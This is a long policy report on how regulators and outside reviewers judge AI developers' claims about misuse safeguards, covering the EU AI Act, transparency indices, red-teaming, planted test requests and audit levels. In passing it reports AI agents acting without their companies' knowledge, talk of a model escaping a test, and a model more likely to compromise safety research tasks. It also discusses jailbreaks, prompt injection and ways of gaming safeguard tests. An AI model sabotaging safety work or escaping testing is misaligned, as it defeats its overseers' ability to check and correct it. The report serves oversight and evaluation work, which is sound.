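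Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A regulator that receives individual reports may therefore still have to ask for the total number of incidents.

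These incidents were not misuse, because no user had asked the models to attack anyone, but they are still relevant to whether developers notice failures. If each of Anthropic's three incidents took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 140,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic could find all three only by searching far more of its records. A small sample of user conversations would probably miss rare misuse for the same reason.

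Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. The exemption would not protect a developer whose safeguards failed on a model it had released.

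### GovAI's recommendations on biological risk

Many of the published safeguard figures concern biological risk. On 19 October 2026, the research organisation GovAI released *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, in which Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues argue that the Act's rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate these risks and what they tell the AI Office. The paper identifies three resulting problems and makes nine recommendations.

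Their first concern is that the AI Office cannot easily compare evaluations from different companies, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, 10 of 100 with only a search engine, and 5 of 100 with only a textbook. A company that used the search engine as its baseline could report that its model doubles the success rate, while one that used the textbook could report that an equally helpful model quadruples it.

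They also point out that most evaluations cover a model's standard public release. Evaluations give less consistent attention to other arrangements that could change the risk, such as trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. A detection rate for the public version does not apply to a version with some of the filters removed. The risk from that version depends on how well the developer vets its customers, protects their accounts and monitors their use.

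The remaining problem is that outsiders can see little of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release. Developers may report in a system card how well a classifier did in a test, but the AI Office would also need to know who hears about a new jailbreak, how quickly they must act, and whether they can restrict the model while engineers work on a fix.

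GovAI groups its recommendations into five priority areas. The table adds an example of what each could mean in practice.

| Priority area | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the risks of trusted access | test the less restricted version separately |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release | specify who must act on a new jailbreak, and by when |
| Report how well safeguards perform and withstand attack | give a detection rate and red-team results for the released version |
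| Link capability thresholds to named responses | state which safeguards must be running once a model can help a novice |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | use the same baseline for every model |

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task. It differs from safeguard performance, but a reader needs both to judge the remaining risk.

The recommendation on safeguard performance would partly repeat the Code, which already requires developers to give the AI Office all relevant test results. More consistent reporting would make those results easier to compare but would not by itself make them public, since GovAI's stated aim is to make assessments more useful for regulatory oversight.

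The recommendations are not binding. GovAI presents them as a way to meet the Code's general requirements, and some depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. They could still influence companies that have not signed the Code, because the Commission also uses it when assessing other ways of complying.

### Guidance from the Commission and statements from companies

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives detailed advice on Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It includes a checklist for assigning these roles.

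Clear responsibilities could help with safeguards. If one manager is responsible for the risk of biological misuse, for example, a colleague who finds a new jailbreak knows whom to tell. A checklist for safeguard tests or Model Reports would help more directly, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the Code. Readers can learn from such a statement which procedures a company says it follows, but they would need test results to judge how well its safeguards work. The Code does not require public summaries of Model Reports to include field figures.

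### What remains confidential

Developers submit their Model Reports and serious-incident reports through the EU SEND platform, which the European Commission says protects the confidentiality of submissions. Virkkunen said all the companies that received the safety questions in August had replied by early November. Outsiders cannot read the replies or the full Model Reports, and they do not know whether the AI Office has found any company's evidence adequate.

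Some of this material could help attackers, and the AI Office may get franker answers if companies trust it to keep secrets. But confidentiality also means the public depends on the Office to check what companies tell it. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They argued that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

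Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. The AI Office was then still analysing the August replies. It would probably have said just as little publicly if the replies had revealed weak safeguards, so the lack of a public finding against a developer is almost no evidence that its safeguards work.

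## How do outside reviewers rate the disclosures?

The public assessments come from academics, campaigners and independent writers, who work mostly from what developers publish. The AI Office has not published a view of the companies' evidence. These reviewers generally rate Anthropic and OpenAI above the other leading developers on safeguards. None of the main reviewers has concluded that a developer's evidence fully supports its safeguard claim.

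Reviewers grade whether a company discloses something, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether it supports the company's claim. These grades can differ, because a company can disclose a lot that outsiders can't check, and even a verifiable figure may be poor evidence about misuse.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count. Academics from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, assessing each company's main model from around spring 2025, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. Seven companies wrote reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public documents themselves. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

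Five of the indicators concern mitigations, the measures a company adds to a model to reduce its risks. A company gets one point each for listing them, linking them to particular risks, publishing tests of how well they work, releasing the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and describing how it protects against model theft.

| Company | Mitigation points (out of 5) | Total score (out of 100) |
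|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 46 |
| Google | 2 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 35 |
| xAI | 0 | 14 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published tests of how well their mitigations worked, and no company had released what others would need to repeat those tests. Google's total score is higher than OpenAI's even though Google disclosed less about mitigations, because the total also covers subjects such as training data and computing power.

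Since the indicators are yes-or-no, a company gets the same point whether its published tests show strong or weak mitigations. This makes sense for an index of transparency, but a high score doesn't mean a company's safeguards are strong. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, but anyone can download the model that Wan and colleagues assessed, and people who run a model on their own computers can easily disable its safeguards.

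The points for bug bounties and enforcement are an even poorer guide to whether a safeguard claim is true. OpenAI got the bounty point for setting out its programme's terms in detail, while Anthropic missed it for leaving out key terms. But Anthropic had published how many people attacked its classifiers, for how long and with what success, while OpenAI had published only rules and prizes. Anthropic also met all five usage policy indicators, including the one on enforcement statistics, although its total of banned accounts does not separate weapons-related misuse from spam.

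Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a less demanding test in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

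This is useful evidence that the drafters were asking for practices already known in the industry. It is much weaker evidence of what companies do, because a promise to test safeguards and a test result can both count as relevant passages. Stelling and colleagues say they did not assess legal compliance. Their study also came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the Commission received the final Code, so the draft it covers was already out of date.

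### Whether outsiders can check it

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked more closely at verification. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models themselves.

The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings the public API does not offer. They saw similar practices across the industry and credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors'.

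Simula's researchers also thought that Anthropic had presented the model as safer than the evidence warranted. They said the card reported that the new model was worse than earlier ones at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed these declines, but under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

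Outsiders also have difficulty verifying how much safeguards reduce misuse. The most direct test would compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. The safeguards also complicated ordinary tests of Fable 5. When they flagged a question sent through the API, the evaluator got a refusal and could either count it as a failure, which measures Fable 5 alone, or send the question to Opus 4.8, which is closer to what a customer would get.

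Simula also objected to a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic apparently meant it to keep people from using Fable 5 to develop competing models. Such a safeguard would not appear in any count of refusals or fallbacks, because the user still gets an answer, only a worse one. Anthropic revised the card on 11 June 2026, two days after the release, to describe a safeguard that sends these requests to an Opus model instead. Simula's summary, published after the government suspended the models on 12 June, did not mention the revision.

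Most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model, according to *Audit Cards* (2025). Without those details, readers cannot tell whether a developer's outside testers were independent experts with full access or paid contractors who saw only the public version.

### Whether the evidence supports the claim

Stein-Perlman came closest to judging safeguard claims directly. In August 2025, he compared four developers' claims about preventing biological misuse with their published evidence.

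One outside reviewer thought OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had given a reasonable outline of their plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though "not a full valid safety case". He also said some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on.

Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. It did not specify that the company used classifiers to block harmful answers, let alone how well they worked. Stein-Perlman could therefore say little about whether the safeguards were good.

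Stein-Perlman considered xAI's claims dubious. The company said it had deployed filters but did not explain what they were. It also said that, even without them, its model answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% when someone used a jailbreak. Yet the model did not refuse direct requests about how to make sarin, a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately chosen narrow but effective safeguards. If so, its figures could be accurate for the requests it tested and still mislead the public about what the model would refuse.

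His criteria fit safeguard claims better than any other reviewer's, but his verdicts are more than a year old and all concern models from 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The experts used 37 indicators in six areas and drew on public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

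| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D- |

The text of the index also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so OpenAI may have changed very little since the previous edition. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, so a lower grade may partly reflect broader criteria.

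Few of the indicators concern misuse safeguards. Those that do include bug bounties, protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and benchmark tests of resistance to misuse. None of the institute's indicator summaries addresses how much misuse a company's deployed classifiers miss. The panel's evidence goes up to 3 June 2026, six days before the release of Fable 5, so the grades do not cover that model's safeguards.

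The panel's comments are more useful than its grades for judging safeguard claims. Reviewers found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds in their safety frameworks, which makes it hard to know what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. They also found that almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers.

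The index lists Anthropic's constitutional classifiers among several efforts that panellists judged "entirely inadequate". That judgement appears under existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It does not mean that panellists found the classifiers fail to block questions about weapons.

### Disclosure, verification and support at Anthropic

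Anthropic's record shows how a company can get different marks depending on what a reviewer asks.

| Anthropic's evidence | Disclosed by Anthropic? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it support the claim that safeguards stop serious misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of banned accounts | yes | no | hardly |
| Fable 5's blocking of school biology questions | only after launch, in general terms | yes, with public exam questions | no |
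| Outside red-teaming of Fable 5.1 | yes | only by repeating the attacks | partly |

A reviewer who counts disclosures would treat the ban total and the red-team results as equally good, although the ban total fails on the other two questions. The biology result is the easiest to verify, but it concerns only harmless requests. The red-team results are the best of the three as evidence about misuse, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the testers found.

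### What four developers publish

The next table compares the four developers that said in 2025 that they relied on safeguards against biological misuse. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on documents from 2025 and 2026. Those for Google DeepMind and xAI are mostly based on what Stein-Perlman found in August 2025, and both companies may have published more since. A dash means the information is unknown, not that the developer hasn't published it.

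| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-refusal rate | partly published | partly published | – | – |
| Classifier cost | partly published | not found | – | – |
| Bounty and red-team results | published | partly published | not found | not found |
| Enforcement counts | partly published | partly published | not found | – |
| Detection rate | partly published | partly published | not found | partly published |

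Disclosures rated "partly published" have very different gaps. Anthropic gave a refusal rate and a running cost for its newer weapons classifiers, but only a rate per session for Fable 5. OpenAI received the rating for false refusals because it published its monitor's precision on a test set, and for red-teaming because its system cards include findings.

On enforcement, Anthropic's mark is based on its total number of bans, and OpenAI's is based mainly on its reports to the authorities. Google's entry is based on its EU transparency report, which leaves out the Gemini chatbot. The detection rates from Anthropic and OpenAI cover only test sets. xAI's figure is the model's own refusal rate, so it does not measure the filters.

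The comparison somewhat supports the usual ranking, which puts Anthropic first, OpenAI second and the others behind them. But Anthropic's lead comes mainly from bounty results and classifier costs. The two companies have the same mark in the table for detection, which matters most for missed misuse.

### How far to trust the reviews

All these reviewers depend heavily on documents that the companies wrote, so a developer with excellent safeguards and a two-page report could get a worse grade than one with mediocre safeguards and a detailed report. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this reliance makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful. Samadi argues in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that system cards help outsiders scrutinise a company but remain under that company's control.

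Reviewers also miss things that companies have published. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found material that the agent missed on eight. Companies could then reply to their draft scores, which rose by about ten points on average. "Not found" in a review, or in the table above, is therefore weak evidence that a company has published nothing.

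Long documents may also impress reviewers more than they should. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the evidence for an earlier edition of its index, recorded that Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 had 122 pages and counted how many dealt with each subject. Nothing indicates that panellists gave marks for length, but a page count doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

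Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had grown to 319 pages, which would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi said he would pass quickly over the parts that had changed little from earlier cards. That is a sensible way to cope with frequent releases, but a reader who does this could easily miss a small change, such as one in how a company defines a false positive.

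Reviewers who use different criteria can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Wan and colleagues scored Google above OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute's panel graded OpenAI above Google DeepMind, and Stein-Perlman found much better evidence of misuse safeguards at OpenAI. All three could be right, because they measured different things. Some criteria have little to do with safeguards or disclosure. For instance, the institute's information-sharing grade takes into account whether a company endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

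Reviewers have no official standard for rating these disclosures. The Code of Practice requires "state of the art" safety measures in several places, but The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies what makes a practice state of the art. More detailed reporting criteria exist for some capability tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies such criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these criteria cover tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology, so a company could meet all of them without reporting anything about its classifiers.

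Changes in criteria make trends hard to interpret too. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Companies may well have become more secretive, since some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the 17-point drop does not measure by how much.

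Some reviewers also repeat figures without the numbers needed to interpret them. Simula's summary reports a finding by the British AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but gives neither rate. The rise could have been from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, which would call for very different responses. Stein-Perlman repeats xAI's claim that its model answered 1% of harmful requests after a jailbreak, but does not say how many requests xAI tried. If xAI tried only 100, the true rate could plausibly have been above 5%.

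Several reviews agree partly because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute's panel used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, an organisation that rates safety frameworks, and a record of safety research from one of Stein-Perlman's websites. Similar grades from two of these reviewers are therefore not fully independent opinions.

Reviewers can also have ties to the field they assess. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the transparency index, was one of the 13 experts who wrote the Code of Practice, and his co-author Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The index discloses both facts and adds that the team finalised the scores before Klyman started at Google and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

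### How developers defend withholding information

The most common defence of withholding details is that they would help attackers. This is persuasive for working jailbreaks and for some statistics. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of harmful requests about one group of pathogens and 80% about another. If the developer published both rates, an attacker would learn which group to ask about. An overall rate would reveal much less.

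Wan and colleagues discuss this defence in connection with model theft. They asked companies only for a general description of their protections, which they thought would compromise security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, both gave one. This suggests that companies can disclose something useful even on a sensitive subject, though it does not prove that every figure reviewers want would be safe to publish.

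Developers can also answer that regulators and government testers see more than the public does. The AI Office is entitled to full Model Reports, and the British institute has worked with unreleased models and internal policies. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 links to a redacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report, so a fuller version evidently exists. A reviewer who gives a poor grade after reading only public documents may therefore underestimate the evidence a company has.

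This defence is reasonable within limits, but it relies on the public trusting a judgement that regulators have mostly not published. It also applies only where a regulator has received and examined the evidence. When Stein-Perlman reviewed the four companies in August 2025, the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

Other companies have declined to take part in reviews. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The index's three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses,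 which is good evidence against that last reason.

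## Which measurements would test the claims, and who could be shown them?

Outside reviewers have had to work with whatever figures developers chose to publish. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead sets out what a developer would have to measure to show that its safeguards keep risk below a stated level, using an invented company as the example.

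### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

The example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing the help such a person would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model with safeguards to answer them. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give). For each red-teamer, the developer draws a curve that plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading safeguards.

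A curve of answers obtained against hours spent is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, and testers take ten hours to get the first one from each of two systems. On one system, the technique they found works on every request, so the other 49 answers take almost no extra time. On the other, each request needs a new technique that takes another ten hours to find, so the total is about 500 hours.

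A red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks, so the invented company leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The company patches the safeguards on its live service every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests in an afternoon. During the test, it therefore also patches after every three answered requests, the most that experts think a novice could use in a day.

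The next step is an "uplift model", which converts hours into risk. Experts estimate how long novices will keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time without an AI assistant and with an unguarded one. Safeguards enter the model only as a delay:

chance of success with safeguards after (working time + evasion time) = chance of success without safeguards after the working time alone

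The table applies this to invented numbers, in which a novice attacker must spend two days evading safeguards for each day of useful work. The novice therefore gets as far in 90 days with the guarded model as in 30 days with the unguarded one.

| Time before the novice gives up | Share of novices | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
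| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 270 days | 10% | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 4% | 0.9% |

The unguarded model adds 3.86 percentage points to the average novice's chance of success, and the guarded model adds 0.76. The safeguards therefore remove about 80% of the added risk. The developer multiplies the added chance by the number of attempts per year and the damage from a successful one to get the expected harm per year, then compares the result with a limit it set in advance.

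Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. For instance, no red team can measure how patient novices are. If 20% of them persisted for 270 days and 30% for 90, the guarded model would add 1.07 points instead of 0.76, even though the safeguards would be just as hard to evade. Outsiders should therefore trust the measured inputs more than the final estimate. The method also works poorly for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, and overly cautious assumptions could raise false alarms.

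### What to track after release

Once a model is public, many more people look for jailbreaks, so the original estimate goes out of date. The invented company keeps its red team working after release. Testers may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal could. If the updated estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the company has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

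Whether a month is fast enough depends on how long an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a service on which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still had to do the rest of the work. In the table above, a novice who started on the day of the jailbreak would reach a 1% chance of success if the company took 30 days to fix the jailbreak, and 5% if it took 90.

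The company must therefore keep measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, how much delay bans add, and how quickly it notices and repairs failures. It must also check that the safeguards are still running, and the example offers little evidence for this beyond the company's own procedures.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is less mathematical and applies to more kinds of misuse. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, against whom and under which assumptions. Developers should then describe the safeguards, document evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and justify their overall conclusion. Third parties should gather or assess some of the evidence.

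As a first step, the institute suggests turning a rule such as "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. This is useful because a company can forbid attacks without stopping anyone, but the requirement is not met if a user succeeds.

The principles come with a template of questions. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute wrote that the remaining problem was which metrics to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. It presented the example safety case as one possible answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reported in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that some developers and outside researchers had begun exploring similar documents and ways to turn safeguard tests into risk estimates.

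### Five missing figures

A developer could support each part of its safeguard claim with a figure that would look worse if that part were false.

| Part of the claim | Figure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards cover every route | share of traffic that passes through them, by route | an open route without classifiers |
| They catch most harmful requests | detection rate on planted test requests | a rate below what the developer's own argument needs |
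| Getting past them takes time and skill | expert hours per successful bypass | a universal jailbreak within a few hours |
| The developer notices and fixes failures | time to detect a bypass, and time to fix it | bypasses that work for months |
| The safeguards are usable enough to stay on | dated record of threshold changes and their effects | looser thresholds and lower detection |

Coverage can fail for a long time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a gap that Anthropic had disclosed in its August risk report. The classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A company can trace its contractors more easily than anonymous customers, so the gap was probably less dangerous than one of the same size on the public service.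 But a refusal rate for Claude.ai, a bounty result and a count of banned accounts could all have been the same with or without the gap.

An average catch rate is not enough, because the share of misuse stopped depends on which routes attackers use. If classifiers cover 99% of traffic and catch 97% of the harmful requests they screen, they would stop about 96% of misuse spread evenly over all routes, but none if attackers found the uncovered 1% and used only that.

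A developer that publishes a figure for expert hours per bypass needs to report the number of bypasses as well as the total hours. If testers find four universal jailbreaks in 2,000 hours, the average is 500 hours each, but with so few finds the 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to 1,800 hours. The developer should also state what counted as a bypass.

Response times have a different bias, because a company can time only the bypasses it notices. Testers can avoid this by using working jailbreaks from test accounts and recording when they started. Suppose they use 20, and the company notices 15, typically within two days, but has missed the other five after two months. The two-day figure covers only the 15 it noticed, and the five misses are the more important result.

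With a record of threshold changes, readers could check whether the other figures still apply. Suppose a company loosens its classifiers, and false refusals fall from 0.4% to 0.1% while detection falls from 97% to 90%. Customers would notice only the drop in false refusals, although the share of harmful requests missed would have risen from 3% to 10%. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it published the change in false refusals but not the change in detection.

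### Why testers need to plant harmful requests

A planted request is a harmful request that a tester sends to the live service from an ordinary-looking account, without warning the people who run the safeguards. The tester knows how many requests they sent, so they can count the ones the safeguards missed.

Suppose a tester plants 300 requests and the safeguards block 291. The detection rate is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 98%. The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

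Detection can be high on average but poor on one route. If 30 of the 300 requests went through a partner's cloud service and all nine misses occurred there, detection was 70% on that route and 100% everywhere else. A sample of 300 is also too small to track modest changes. If misses doubled from nine to 18 the next month, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time with unchanged safeguards.

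The alternative is to look for missed misuse in real traffic. Suppose that 5 in every 100 million allowed requests are harmful, on a service that handles billions. The chance that a random review of n requests finds none of them is

P(no finds) = (1 − 5/100,000,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/20,000,000)

Reviewers would have to read about 60 million requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was harmful. On average they would find three, which is too few to tell whether misuse was rising. If the service had handled only 100 million requests in total, exactly five of them harmful, reviewers would still have to read about 45 million for the same chance.

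An automated reviewer could read 60 million requests far more cheaply than people could. If it raised one false alarm per 100,000 requests, people would have to check about 600, which is manageable. But a reviewer built like the classifier will tend to miss the same disguised requests, which is a bigger problem than the false alarms.

Planted requests can also help estimate how many real harmful requests get past the live classifiers. Suppose some planted requests get through, and the automated reviewer later catches 60% of them. If it also finds 30 real harmful requests that got through, the developer can estimate the total at about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). The estimate holds only if real attackers' requests are about as easy to recognise as the testers'.

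This dependence on resemblance is the main weakness of planted tests, as of any test set. Single questions also leave out much of what attackers do. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Testers should therefore also plant whole conversations and tasks split into harmless-looking parts, like the ones that got exploits out of Fable 5.1. Planted tests cannot show how many real users attempt misuse.

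The tests also carry some danger, because the tester may receive hazardous instructions when a safeguard misses a harmful request. Testers can use less dangerous substitute questions, but Clymer and colleagues note that the answers to these may be available on the internet. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer would probably need vetted testers who work under the same security rules as its own staff.

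### Four objections

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic again objects that some safety information would help attackers, and adds that some is commercially sensitive. These concerns justify withholding working jailbreaks, exact thresholds and the names of unguarded routes, but not overall rates. A very bad rate could attract attackers, but the developer could publish it after fixing the problem.

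Privacy is a good reason not to let outsiders read 60 million conversations. Planted tests largely avoid this problem, because the testers need to read only their own conversations. Searching stored conversations for missed misuse is more intrusive, so the developer could do that itself, and an auditor could plant conversations to check how well the search finds them.

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 2,000 hours of expert red-teaming would cost $400,000. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Smaller developers would find the cost harder to afford, but many offer models not dangerous enough to need these tests.

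Gaming is harder to prevent. A company that expects outsiders to judge it by planted requests could train its classifiers on similar ones, or learn to recognise the testers' accounts. Outsiders can make this harder by writing the requests themselves, replacing them after each round and varying the accounts. The invented company in the example safety case also promises not to train on red-team queries except through its ordinary patching. Some gaming would remain, but a company that keeps scoring well against new attacks written by someone else has probably improved its safeguards.

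### Who could see what

Most of these objections are about who sees the details, so a developer could show some readers more than others. The British institute suggests something similar, with third parties reviewing the developer's justification and the public getting a version that may be redacted. The table applies this idea to the five figures.

| Figure | Public summary | Auditors, in confidence | Regulators, with full access |
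|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of all traffic, and any long gaps | share by route | system records behind the shares |
| Detection | rate, interval and number of requests | results by subject and technique | the requests, and the answers that got through |
| Expert hours | hours, successes and definition of success | testers' reports | working jailbreaks |
| Response | typical times, and number of bypasses missed | timeline of each case | internal messages and decisions |
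| Threshold changes | dates, with effects on detection and refusals | the thresholds | internal reasons for each change |

The EU Code of Practice already gives the AI Office and independent evaluators some of this access, but it does not require the figures in the public column. Those figures would let readers test part of a claim without learning how to defeat the safeguards. Readers would still have to trust that the developer had measured them honestly, which an auditor should check.

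### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more internal information, depend less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Auditors take still less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading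 developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

For a 97% detection rate, an AAL-1 auditor might review the developer's test and confirm the arithmetic. An AAL-2 auditor might also choose new requests and check system records to see whether the classifiers were running on every route. Neither could fully rule out that the developer had altered the records.

Under the proposal, auditors would also define their own metrics where necessary instead of accepting the company's. They would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A new classifier threshold, for example, could invalidate an old detection rate.

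Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look closely at the recommendations on how much auditing companies need, but it does not make the distinction between levels less useful.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the companies. Little of the announced work concerns misuse safeguards.

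SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, comes closest to being an outsider who could be shown these measurements. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which allows only narrow investigations and requires the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding both the scope of investigation and the freedom to publish after the review.

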